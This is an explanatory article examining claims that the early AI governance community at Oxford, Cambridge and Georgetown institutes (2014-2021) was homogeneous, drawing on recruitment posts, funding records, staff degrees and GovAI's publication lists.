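# Demographic and ideological homogeneity of the early AI governance community

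## The early AI governance community and what is said about its makeup

AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, institutions and policies that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). It has been a named field for about a decade. In the mid-2010s a small number of researchers began to ask how governments, companies and international bodies should handle AI systems far more capable than any at the time. Most of them worked at a few institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and later Washington, often with money from one donor organisation in San Francisco. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and directs careers and donations accordingly. The early AI governance community consisted of the people who worked on the governance of advanced AI at these institutes and funders between about 2014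 and 2021.

Critics inside and outside the movement have said that the members of this community were too much alike. They broadly argue that members were young and mostly male, had studied philosophy or economics, and agreed about what mattered, so the field had too little expertise in law, political science and particular regions of the world. The community's makeup matters more because its influence has grown. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of the Oxford group, has since trained hundreds of people. GovAI lists alumni who have held posts in the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

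### A field about systems that did not yet exist

Allan Dafoe, who directed the Oxford group, wrote the field's first research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018). He asked how humanity could best get through the transition to "advanced AI", meaning systems substantially more capable and more dangerous than those of 2018. He distinguished governance research, which studies the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use AI, from technical AI safety, which studies how to build systems that behave as intended.

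Dafoe compared AI governance to planning a new city. Planning a city requires someone who knows the price and strength of steel, just as AI governance requires someone who can forecast what the technology will be able to do. It also requires someone who understands the quarrels between developers, residents and businesses, as governance researchers have to understand the rivalries of firms and states. Finally, someone has to draw up a master plan that people could agree on. Dafoe was concerned about dictatorships that surveillance makes almost impossible to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values, and competition so fierce that everyone gives up what they care about to keep pace.

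The older research on AI ethics, privacy and algorithmic fairness started from systems already in use. Researchers asked whether a program that scores loan applicants treats some groups worse than others, what a company may do with the personal data it holds, and who answers for a wrong decision. Such harms are already occurring, the people affected can often be identified, and existing law on discrimination or data protection is relevant to them. Dafoe's central cases lay in the future, so he and his colleagues had to reason from forecasts, formal models and historical comparisons. That probably affected who was drawn to the subject, since a philosopher used to hypothetical cases may be more comfortable with this work than a lawyer, who can do little with a machine nobody has built.

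Dafoe chose to focus on extreme risks partly because he thought markets were less likely to deal with them, and partly because he was writing for readers who already gave priority to extreme stakes, among them "many in the Effective Altruism community". He thought a broad definition of the subject would let his colleagues learn from the wider discussion of AI's effects but might distract them from the effects that mattered most, so he settled on a definition between broad and narrow.

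The two kinds of work overlapped. Dafoe's agenda has sections on inequality, job losses and surveillance. GovAI reported that in 2018 his team took part in a working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI at the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies and non-profits. Dafoe also called for much of the expertise that critics later said was missing. He thought international security, which political scientists have studied for generations, was potentially the most important topic. He warned readers that he was writing about matters beyond his competence and invited specialists to fill the gaps.

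### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism took shape around 2010, with philosophers at Oxford among its founders. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) traces the movement's main principle to a demand for evidence: people and charities should decide where to give money or time by asking what will do most for the world's welfare. Effective altruists therefore compare whole causes, such as malaria, factory farming and the risk of human extinction. They usually rank a cause by its importance (how much is at stake), its tractability (how far extra effort would help) and its neglectedness (how little others are doing).

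Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The usual argument starts by assuming that people who will live in a thousand years count as much as people alive now. Because there could be an enormous number of future people, anything that changes their prospects even slightly may outweigh most benefits to the present generation. Someone can accept the premise and still doubt the conclusion, for instance because nobody can foresee what an action today will do in a thousand years.

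An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, which could happen even if people survive, such as under a worldwide tyranny that never ends. On the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page, the term refers only to threats to the existence of the species.

Together, these ideas lead easily to an interest in AI governance. Someone who gives great weight to the distant future will care about existential risks. If they also believe that advanced AI may be among the largest of those risks, and that hardly anyone is working on its politics, they will rank the subject very high. In GovAI's report for 2018, Dafoe called AI governance the most important global issue of the coming decades and "highly neglected". In his agenda, he told researchers to pick questions that were important, tractable and neglected, which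 are the movement's three tests.

A person can work on advanced AI because they worry about an arms race between the United States and China, or about a police state with perfect surveillance, without holding any theory of what we owe to distant generations. Working on advanced AI is therefore weak evidence that somebody was an effective altruist or a longtermist.

### The early institutions

The oldest of the institutes was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. His bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that far surpass humans, brought the subject to a wide audience. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a history of the institute, Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, explains that safety work led to governance because even if engineers learned to build safe AI, someone would still have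 to make sure that companies and states did so. Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program.

That programme became GovAI, for which sources give three founding dates. GovAI now traces its origins to a group that Dafoe started at Yale in 2016, while Sandberg dates the Oxford programme to 2017. When GovAI announced its departure from Oxford to the effective altruism community, it gave the date as 2018, the year it began to call itself a centre. It left the university in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. Sandberg attributes the departure to the philosophy faculty's restrictions, while GovAI's announcement cited Dafoe's move to a senior post at DeepMind, which the university would not let him combine with his Oxford post. The two explanations are compatible. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after the faculty froze FHI's hiring and then declined to renew its remaining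 contracts.

Cambridge had two centres. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, although its first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us* page. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed on 19 October 2016 with a £10 million grant (University of Cambridge, 2016). It was meant to consider CSER's concerns about advanced AI alongside other subjects, such as autonomous weapons and the responsible development of technology. Since 2023 both centres have belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

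The main addition in Washington was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which opened in early 2019 to study what AI and other new technologies mean for national security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. Matheny said in Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that policymakers' demand for AI analysis had grown much faster than the supply.

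Two other organisations did little of the research themselves but had considerable influence on who did it. The philosopher William MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a working life, in October 2011 to advise young people on careers that do good. It was part of Effective Ventures, an umbrella body for effective altruist projects, until 1 April 2025, and says it has since narrowed its main focus to advanced AI.

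Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its work on AI safety and security to 2015. Sandberg calls Open Philanthropy FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though much of the 2018 grant went unspent because the faculty limited hiring. Open Philanthropy also gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to launch CSET. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry, it had given GovAI nearly $3 million by July 2022, several times what the movement's smaller funds had contributed. The Leverhulme Centre was the exception,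 since its founding grant came from the Leverhulme Trust, an old British funder of academic research with no connection to the movement.

### Four claims inside one charge

The statement that the field was homogeneous is too vague to check because it combines at least four claims that each need a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | What critics allege | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Members were young and mostly male | Ages and genders of staff, fellows and authors |
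| Disciplinary | They had studied philosophy, economics or a technical subject, and seldom law, politics or a world region | Degrees and previous jobs |
| Ideological | They shared the outlook of effective altruism and longtermism, and similar views on AI risk | Surveys of belief, published arguments |
| Social | They came in through the same groups, conferences and acquaintances | Job advertisements, referrals, earlier affiliations |

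Homogeneity means similarity among members, which may be demographic, disciplinary or ideological. Critics tend to explain it by saying that people joined the community through social connections. That may be right, but an institute that recruits only among friends can still end up with several lawyers, and an open competition can select mostly young men with philosophy degrees if hardly anyone else applies. A headcount also can't establish whether the similarity did any harm.

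The social claim has the most visible support at the outset. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went from administering FHI to being CSER's founding executive director, and later developed the proposal for the Leverhulme Centre. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), which announced that centre with Bostrom in charge of its Oxford branch, opens with praise for the 80,000 Hours guide to careers in AI risk. GovAI's researchers gave six talks at the effective altruism movement's EA Global conferences in 2018. An undated Idealist listing, *Effective Ventures*, puts GovAI under the same umbrella as 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. These links establish that the institutions were close, but not how any particular researcher got a job.

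The initial evidence about the community's disciplines is conflicting. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) named philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics as examples of the fields it drew on, which is close to the critics' list. But the journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. GovAI's *About us* page of January 2019 also named international security, the history of technology, law and public opinion among its approaches, though this does not show that it employed specialists in those fields.

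### No census, and two misleading substitutes

Nobody has taken a census of the AI governance field, in its early years or since. The available evidence is partial and comes from staff pages, annual reports, grant records, interviews, and the recollections of people who were there. Sandberg, for example, calls FHI's junior researchers diverse but gives no figures, and he warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased.

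The numbers are also very small. GovAI had five full-time researchers at the end of 2018, so one appointment could change any percentage by about 20 points. The result also depends heavily on whether the count includes affiliates from Yale or ETH Zurich who came and went.

Direct counts are scarce, so writers on the subject often use figures about effective altruists. Taillandier and colleagues, relying largely on a 2019 survey, describe the movement's members as mostly male, white, aged 25 to 34 and living in the United States or Britain, and report that more than nine in ten have a degree. These figures cannot be assumed to describe the governance researchers, who were a small and unrepresentative part of the movement, and some of whom did not belong to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the movement were 70 per cent male and supplied half of the field, while the other half came from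 policy schools with equal numbers of men and women. The field would then be 60 per cent male, but only if the effective altruists who chose governance resembled the rest of the movement.

The same goes for remarks about expertise. One person interviewed by Taillandier and colleagues said that everyone who had championed the movement's causes was self-taught, but the examples were charity evaluators and a safety researcher, not people who worked on governance.

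Figures for technical AI safety researchers are the other common substitute. These researchers shared funders and conferences with the governance researchers, but they came mainly from computer science and mathematics, where men have long outnumbered women for reasons unrelated to governance. Counts from after 2021 have a different problem, even when they cover governance staff, because by then GovAI had left Oxford and the field had begun to fill with people whom the early community never recruited.

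## How the first researchers were recruited, 2014 to 2017

In 2014 the field had almost no jobs. Sebastian Farquhar, then at FHI, estimated in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) that organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines spent $1.75 million that year. Nearly all of it went through FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a technical research non-profit. By 2016 the total had reached about $6.6 million, but most of the growth was in technical AI safety. Budgets for "AI strategy", the usual term for AI governance at the time, rose by only about 20 per cent that year. FHI was the only large strategy centre, and members of the new group at Yale mostly worked for little or no pay. People who take such work usually care about the subject already and can afford to go without a full salary.

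In December 2015 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) advertised four research posts for people with backgrounds such as computer science, mathematics, economics, technology policy or philosophy. For the AI policy post, it suggested economics, political science, social science or risk analysis. In *The Future of Humanity Institute is hiring*, a notice for another post, FHI said that experience with effective altruism might be an advantage but was not essential. That notice probably dates from 2016, judging by its vacancy number. The Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge also advertised for an AI policy researcher in *Cambridge Postdoc Job* (2017), and included law, political science and public policy among the relevant fields.

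The early institutes recruited outside their circles of friends as well as within them, and in some advertisements they asked for the same disciplines that critics later found missing. An advertisement mainly shows whom an employer will consider, but in September 2017 FHI's recruiter explained whom he most wanted and why.

### Flynn's argument that most people should wait

Carrick Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year, and managed its AI strategy programme, when he published *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017) on the EA Forum. He wrote it in a personal capacity, for effective altruists and others who already wanted to work on the subject. Allan Dafoe and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy were among those who commented on drafts, though Flynn warned readers not to take this as endorsement. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", so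 it is evidence only of his views in 2017.

Flynn thought that nobody could yet answer policy questions such as whether a government should set up a national AI laboratory or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He believed the answers depended on larger questions that nobody had stated clearly, such as whether one group or many would end up controlling advanced AI, and how an arms race might start or stop. He called clarifying these larger questions "disentanglement research", meaning research in an area that has no settled concepts or methods.

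Ben Garfinkel, who later became GovAI's director, supplied an example for the post's endnotes. AI might improve piece by piece, as industrial technology did, or it might jump from roughly its present level to beyond human ability at nearly everything. Several writers had ideas about what would happen but struggled to explain them to one another, partly because terms like "artificial general intelligence" were vague. A good list of scenarios would let people say that a policy helps in scenarios A and B but not in C. An economist or a lawyer could then study the policy under scenario A without first settling how AI will develop.

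Flynn thought few people could do this work. He had tried and failed, and had watched cleverer people struggle. He thought the ability was a separate aptitude that did not necessarily go with other talents or with expertise. He could recognise the results, as one can recognise a great novel, but he couldn't say how anyone produced them. In his view, the only good predictor of the skill was past success at this kind of research.

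Flynn thought most policy work would have to wait, because it is hard to pass a law that reverses one you have just lobbied for, and much easier to start an arms race than to end it. He considered only three or four recommendations to governments safe: fund safety research, commit to the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, pay for joint research projects between countries. He concluded that a large majority of the people who wanted to help, including very talented ones, could not yet do so directly. He advised them to go to graduate school or get into positions of influence, especially in the US government, and be ready to act when the strategy became clear.

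Some commenters on Flynn's post objected at the time. One, who had experience of the medical establishment, predicted that ten smart effective altruists theorising about it would come up with nonsense that an insider could refute in minutes. The commenter argued that if AI strategy depends on how governments and companies behave, years spent inside them may be worth more than conceptual skill. Another pointed out that China had just released a national AI strategy and that Washington think tanks were hiring, and argued that if the strategists held back, other people would make the policy with less thought.

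Both objections seem strong. Flynn assumed that concepts come before policy, but people often learn which questions matter by working on a particular law or negotiation. His caution is easier to defend for measures that would be hard to undo, and he didn't claim that every measure would be.

### Whom the argument favoured

It was awkward to require a record of success in a field that hardly existed. Only people who had already been thinking about advanced AI could have untangled questions about it, and few outside FHI and the circles around it had. In principle, people from any discipline could have the skill. When a reader asked which existing disciplines were closest, Flynn put "really well done analytic philosophy" first, with Nick Bostrom as the model, and added that mathematicians and theoretical physicists often did something similar. He also mentioned Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear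 strategy and Ronald Coase's in economics.

Flynn also suggested that newcomers test themselves by reading around, finding a "sticky" problem, trying to untangle it and sending in the result if it went well. One reader had searched FHI's website for examples of disentanglement research and found none. Another proposed that FHI grade answers to a short essay question that anybody could complete in an afternoon, which would have given outsiders a defined way to show their ability. Without such a test, selection depended on people at FHI recognising good work when they saw it, which probably helped candidates who already wrote and argued like them.

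It also helped to know people, because much of the thinking was not public. Miles Brundage, a researcher at FHI, said in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017) that some of it was in internal Google Docs, and that the obvious next step after reading what was available was to contact the researchers. Flynn advised readers to go to effective altruism meet-ups and conferences "even if it is inconvenient", and to keep up with the movement's forums and newsletters, partly to hear about new programmes for entering the field. He wrote that AI strategy and policy would ideally become "a sub-community within EA and a strong self-reinforcing career network".

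Flynn himself got into FHI about two years earlier on a three-week contract as a temporary office manager, having flown from the United States at four days' notice. He said he had a strong CV and his case was unlikely to be typical, and one of his reviewers warned against encouraging qualified people to take junior jobs in the hope of moving into research. Still, Flynn recommended junior operations posts to people fresh out of college, as a way to learn the field "through osmosis" and build contacts in the movement. This route is open only to people who hear about such jobs and are free to take them at short notice.

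FHI also had little capacity to support new staff. It needed to fill four operations posts within months, and Flynn thought the shortage of managers and administrators made it harder to build research groups. He therefore looked for people who could work "somewhat independently". Together, the criteria favoured generalists who were good at abstract reasoning, already knew the movement and needed little supervision. None of the criteria mentioned age or gender. Lawyers and China specialists could have met them, but the criteria gave no particular weight to their expertise.

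A second list in the same post did give weight to it. Flynn wrote that the field also needed people with:

- Mandarin, or knowledge of Chinese politics or of China's machine-learning researchers
- international relations, including international law, the design of institutions and the history of transformative technologies
- senior experience in policy, diplomacy or defence
- forecasting
- quantitative social science, such as economics or survey analysis
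- law or policy more generally

Flynn asked people with these skills to contact him even if they were unsure whether they were good enough. This is hard to square with the claim that the early recruiters did not see what they lacked, because Flynn publicly identified the gap, although he ranked these skills below disentanglement. His request does not show whether the institutes then hired such people.

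Dafoe was less inclined to make the specialists wait. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that disentangling the questions seemed the highest priority but was hard to do at scale. He thought researchers had already identified enough well-defined problems for "normal science", including work for diplomatic historians and scholars of international relations. Yet the way in that he described was just as informal as Flynn's, and consisted partly of emailing someone, who might be Flynn. Asked what he would look for in a doctoral student, Dafoe said that intelligence and drive mattered most. He added that people from less useful backgrounds could probably retrain within a year, a belief that gives an employer less reason to hold out for a candidate with the right degree.

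### The 80,000 Hours guide

Three months before Flynn's post, 80,000 Hours published the *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017). FHI described the guide as an attempt to expand the pipeline of workers for AI strategy (*FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)*, Future of Life Institute, 2017). Brundage, who was not a philosopher, had worked on energy policy in Washington and was finishing a doctorate on the social dimensions of science and technology.

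Brundage described four roles: research, work inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruiting others. He recommended research to people with experience of it, because there were still few good proposals to advocate. Flynn held a similar view but told most readers to prepare and wait, whereas Brundage told them to "dive in headfirst". He considered a job on nearer-term problems, such as driverless cars, a sensible way to gain experience.

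Brundage's list of useful subjects was much broader than philosophy and economics. It also included AI, law, political science, public policy, security studies and several other social sciences. He advised readers to know something of many disciplines and to have deep expertise in at least one, and suggested that undergraduates could combine computer science with political science, public policy or economics. He also wrote that experts in security and intelligence were underrepresented in AI policy, which was another case of someone at FHI publicly pointing out a gap.

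The guide's remarks on law help explain another gap. According to Brundage, many people in AI policy were lawyers, and their conference series, We Robot, dealt mostly with short-term matters such as liability. He estimated that less than 10 per cent of all AI policy work concerned the highly capable systems of the future. If that is right, lawyers interested in AI were not scarce in 2017, but they were working on other problems, and FHI would have had to persuade them to switch.

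The guide's advice on getting hired resembles Flynn's post. Brundage told readers to get to know the right people so they would hear about jobs or be recommended for them, and to ask about unlisted positions. He suggested local effective altruism groups, government internships, party politics and the big AI conferences as places to gain skills and find like-minded collaborators. In an appendix, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy recommended that smart and "very self-directed" people test whether they could make progress on a strategic question by spending 50 to 500 hours on it, or between one week and three months of full-time work. He suggested that people who couldn't fund this time themselves apply for an EA Grant or raise money, so even the trial might depend on the movement's money. When asked about possible doctoral supervisors, he could name only Dafoe as a good bet.

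### The case for recruiting through a movement

Karnofsky had set out much of the reasoning a year earlier, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had once assumed that if AI were really dangerous, the relevant experts would be worried, and that their silence probably meant they had good reasons not to be. By 2016 he had concluded that no field, academic or otherwise, contained the relevant expertise, because the risks combined technical and social questions that no field covered. The attention these risks had received came largely, though not exclusively, from effective altruists. If almost everyone who has thought about a problem belongs to one movement, a recruiter who wants such people will end up hiring from that movement even without preferring its members.

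Karnofsky also valued shared aims in themselves. He thought people who accepted the goal of doing as much good as possible were unusually useful as collaborators and critics, because they could argue about means without first having to agree on ends. He reported that the movement had already supplied strong job candidates to GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Shared aims probably also reduced the need for supervision. The few managers at a small institute can more safely leave a researcher alone for months if they trust the researcher to choose questions for the same reasons they would. Karnofsky added that he also valued criticism from people who rejected the whole premise and who had insights and abilities that he and his colleagues lacked.

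Lack of money is a good explanation for the field's narrow recruitment in the first years, since a field that pays little or nothing can't compete for an experienced diplomat. It is a weaker explanation by 2017. In July of that year the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) called its finances healthy. It expected to spend about £1.3 million that year across all its subjects, and said in the Future of Life Institute's update that its funds and pledges would last until early 2020 if it made three new hires and then stopped growing. By then FHI was shorter of people to manage researchers than of money to pay them.

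Karnofsky was right that nobody in 2016 was an expert on governing superhuman machines, but there were experts on arms control, export restrictions and the Chinese state. Dafoe's team was itself reading about the failed attempts in the 1940s to put nuclear weapons under international control. The lack of a single expert field is a reason to hire some generalists who can connect the parts. It isn't a reason to avoid hiring people who know one part well, and Flynn never said it was.

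People close to the field were already suggesting other ways to recruit. A commenter on Flynn's post asked why people were working to help effective altruists discover AI strategy when professors hold office hours. The commenter proposed small teams that would each include a machine-learning expert, a historian, a policy specialist and one effective altruist. In the AI Impacts article, Farquhar proposed a master's or doctoral course in AI strategy at an existing university.

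## Who staffed the first institutes, 2018 to 2021

When Flynn asked for lawyers, China specialists and scholars of international relations in 2017, the Oxford team already included Flynn, a lawyer, and Dafoe, a political scientist. By 2018 it also included Jeffrey Ding, who wrote a report on China's AI strategy that year. These examples seem to count against the claim that the people who started the field had studied philosophy and economics. Three people are weak evidence, but the claim could be checked against a longer list.

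According to its annual reports, GovAI grew from five full-time researchers in 2018 to seven in 2019, when it also had 16 affiliates and collaborators. By the end of 2020 it had nine researchers and 21 affiliates. It gave no headcount for 2021, the year it left Oxford. None of the reports has a full list of researchers or their degrees, so any tally has to combine the names in them with biographies published elsewhere.

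### Five researchers and their degrees

The table covers five people who ran GovAI or did research there in these years, and whose biographies mention what they studied.

| Person | Work at GovAI | Highest degree, or doctorate in progress | Earlier degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Director until 2021 | Doctorate, political science | Not stated |
| Carrick Flynn | Founding assistant director | Law degree (J.D.) | Economics and international studies |
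| Jade Leung | Researcher, also project manager from 2018 | Doctorate on the politics of emerging technologies, 2019 | Engineering; environmental policy |
| Jeffrey Ding | Researcher | Doctorate, international relations | Not stated |
| Ben Garfinkel | Researcher, acting director from 2021 | Doctoral study, international relations | Physics, mathematics and philosophy (one degree) |

Nobody in the table has their highest degree in philosophy or economics. Three of the five did doctoral work in political science or international relations, and Leung's thesis is close to those subjects. She compared how control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography shifted as each matured, and asked what that might mean for AI.

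Dafoe's background is the clearest case against the claim. He wrote his dissertation on deterring terrorism, according to *Allan Dafoe*, a profile from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict. At Yale he worked on peace between great powers and on reputation and honour as motives for war. He also taught the final statistics course for doctoral students in political science, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. Ding later became an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University, according to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China.

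The result depends on the year and on whether earlier degrees count, so a critic and a defender could both describe the same five people accurately and reach different conclusions. Flynn's first degree was in economics and international studies, according to CSET's *Carrick Flynn*. Garfinkel took a single degree at Yale that combined physics with mathematics and philosophy, according to GovAI's *Ben Garfinkel*. At least two of the five had therefore studied philosophy or economics, and the number could be higher, since the biographies of Dafoe and Ding leave out their first degrees. Garfinkel took up a doctoral scholarship only in 2019, so in 2018 his only formal training was in physics, mathematics and philosophy.

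Degrees are also a poor guide to what these people knew. Leung arrived in Oxford with a degree in engineering and was finishing another in environmental policy. According to the Rhodes Trust's *Jade Leung*, she then planned to study how to assess water, energy and transport infrastructure. Three years later she had a doctorate on who will govern AI. Garfinkel wrote in GovAI's report for 2021 that many people in the field had retrained to enter it. Dafoe had expected such retraining to work, but nobody seems to have tested how well it did.

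### Who counts as staff

The five people in the table may not be the five full-time researchers of 2018. The closest thing to a group list is a photograph of the governance programme's launch in 2017, which Sandberg reproduces in his history of FHI. It shows nine people, including Dafoe, Flynn, Leung and Garfinkel, but not Ding. It also shows Nick Bostrom, who directed the whole institute, and Baobao Zhang, whom GovAI later listed as an affiliate.

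Bostrom is the difficult case because he was not on Dafoe's team, but GovAI listed his paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" among its own research for both 2018 and 2019. In it he suggests that civilisation will almost certainly be devastated at some level of technology unless the world is much better governed than it is now. Counting him on that basis would add a very influential philosopher to the table.

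GovAI's own labels are too inconsistent to settle such cases. Its list of publications for 2020 marks some authors as affiliates and generally leaves its own researchers unmarked, but Carina Prunkl, who worked at Oxford's Ethics in AI Institute, and Leung are each marked as affiliates on one paper and unmarked on another. Leung left during 2020 and Flynn had already moved to CSET, so at most three people in the table were among that year's nine core researchers. Including the other six could completely change the result. Toby Shevlane, for example, joined as a researcher in 2019, but GovAI's reports do not include his field of study. The tally probably also overrepresents people who became directors or professors, because they tend to have detailed biographies.

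Including senior visitors moves the result further from philosophy. In 2020 GovAI took on two political scientists as visiting senior research fellows, Robert Trager of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Joslyn Barnhart of the University of California, San Diego. Adding them to the table would bring the number of specialists in politics or international relations to five out of seven. That year they published a paper with Dafoe and Elizabeth Saunders of Georgetown on whether giving women the vote makes democracies less likely to fight one another. It is an ordinary political science paper, unrelated to AI, and it appeared in a leading journal whose contributors know the subject well.

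The affiliates added more variety, but it is hard to know how much they contributed. Those who joined in 2019 included Ulrike Franke and Brian Tse as policy affiliates and Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher, as a research affiliate. Hiski Haukkala, of the University of Tampere in Finland, also joined that year as a "policy expert". Some affiliates spent long periods in Oxford. Others had full-time jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind or a university, and their connection to GovAI may have amounted to one joint paper. A 2020 report on how AI developers could let outsiders verify their claims had 59 authors, of whom three were GovAI researchers and six were affiliates.

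Dafoe described his team as diverse, mentioning "political scientists, philosophers, physicists, engineers, lawyers, and more" in University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Allan Dafoe*. He may have had many people in mind, but four of the five people in the table cover every discipline he named. Dafoe is the political scientist, Flynn the lawyer and Leung the engineer, while Garfinkel accounts for both physics and philosophy. The list doesn't show whether a discipline was represented by several people or by one person who had studied it.

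### What the team published

Publications offer another way to test the claim, and they don't depend on anyone's biography. For 2021 GovAI sorted 24 works by its team and their co-authors under subject headings:

- political science and international relations: seven
- law and policy: six
- economics: four
- surveys: two
- "cooperative AI", meaning AI systems that can cooperate with people and with each other: two
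- computer science and other technologies: two
- history: one

The list has no heading for philosophy. Its headings are only a rough guide to subject, since two of the six works under law and policy are about the ethics statements that a machine-learning conference asked authors to write. Still, a group of philosophers would be unlikely to produce a list like this.

The list is less impressive than it looks because its political science and economics depended on three people. Dafoe or Ding wrote or co-wrote all seven works in political science. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who had joined GovAI's network as an affiliate, co-wrote all four in economics. GovAI had real expertise in international relations, but two people wrote or co-wrote most of its published work in the subject. Its economics depended on one person with a job in another country. The critics' phrase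 "philosophy and economics" is therefore wrong about economics, because GovAI seems to have had too few economists on its own staff to fit the description.

The expertise was narrow even within political science. Dafoe, Trager and Barnhart all worked on war, threats and reputation between states. Ding worked on technology and national power, with China as his main case. This expertise is more useful for understanding an arms race than for working out how a regulator should inspect a company, which is a question for people who study public administration or regulation.

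### A philosophy institute as host

The claim fits the institutes' founders better. Of the six founders and first directors of FHI, GovAI, CSER and CSET, two were philosophers, Bostrom and Price. None was known as an academic economist, and philosophy was overrepresented for a subject that concerns governments and companies.

GovAI was based at FHI, which belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty, and people who wanted to join GovAI in 2019 or 2020 wrote to an email address at that faculty. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic, so the seven governance researchers of 2019 were a minority there. One FHI vacancy that the Future of Life Institute (2015) publicised called for interdisciplinary research in "philosophy, mathematics and/or economics" and required familiarity with the moral and factual questions around existential risk. These requirements are very close to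 the critics' description, but the vacancy came two years before Dafoe's programme began.

A host institution can influence what researchers work on, whatever their training. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote a chapter on public policy for superintelligent AI for a volume on the ethics of AI, and GovAI included it in its reports for 2018 and 2020. They began by asking what would be distinctive about a world with machines far more capable than people. From those features they derived considerations that should carry more weight in long-term AI policy than in other policy. Two of the three had trained in politics and law, yet they used the method Flynn associated with Bostrom, clarifying a hypothetical situation before looking at any actual law or institution.

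Garfinkel and Dafoe did almost the reverse in a paper on the "offense-defense balance", a standard idea in the study of war that compares how easy it is to attack with how easy it is to defend. They used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws to study how this balance changes as both sides invest more. In both models, extra investment favours the attacker while spending is low and the defender once spending is high enough. This matters because AI could increase the effective effort on both sides, for instance by finding software flaws faster. A researcher whose first degree was in physics, mathematics and philosophy was working on a problem from security studies, and the paper was published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*.

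The two works suggest that a researcher's intellectual style could differ from their training, whether or not they had trained in philosophy. Critics who call the early work philosophical may be right about many of its questions but wrong about the researchers' degrees. In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, Dafoe acknowledged the influence of the host institute, FHI, thanking it for "a truly long-term perspective", and mentioned growing links with Oxford's departments of politics and computer science.

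FHI's hiring practices probably strengthened its style. According to Sandberg, FHI played down credentials and "staying in one's lane", and its members often found applicants too narrowly focused. FHI gave researchers two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent of them. Sandberg thinks this selected for people who loved the intellectual work rather than careerists. It would also have selected for people who enjoyed FHI's kind of conversation. A regulatory lawyer who wanted to spend five years on one area of law might have passed the first interview but not stayed.

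Some of the narrowness came from the university. Sandberg reports that senior appointments were "nearly impossible to arrange" when the candidate's discipline belonged to a different faculty, and that the faculty's insistence on conventional academic careers practically prevented FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups. He had reason to blame the faculty, which had just closed the institute where he was a senior member. But the restriction is believable, and it could help explain why GovAI relied so heavily on visitors and affiliates. A political scientist with a post in California, for example, could become an affiliate without the philosophy faculty having to approve a permanent appointment.

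The restriction mattered less for students. In 2018 FHI began to fund doctoral students, who came from law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, among other subjects. The students therefore had more varied academic backgrounds than the senior staff, who decided which questions deserved attention.

### Cambridge and Washington

CSER's researchers came from a wider range of disciplines than those on FHI's governance team. In its report on the second half of 2018, CSER introduced three incoming researchers. Luke Kemp had a background in international relations and climate negotiations and had been working as an economics consultant. Lauren Holt was a zoologist and ecologist. Asaf Tzachor had just finished a doctorate in a department of science and public policy and had been head of strategy at Israel's environment ministry. Their colleague Julius Weitzdörfer worked on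 disaster law in Japan. One philosopher, Adrian Currie, left in September 2018 for a lectureship at Exeter.

Judging by these names, CSER does not fit the claim about philosophy and economics. But CSER also studied pandemics, ecological collapse and other dangers, and it hired none of its three newcomers to work on AI. Kemp was to work on forecasting extreme risks from technology in general, Holt on biological risks and Tzachor on the food system. Weitzdörfer's legal work was about disasters such as Fukushima. It would be misleading to count a zoologist as part of the AI governance field because a colleague studied AI.

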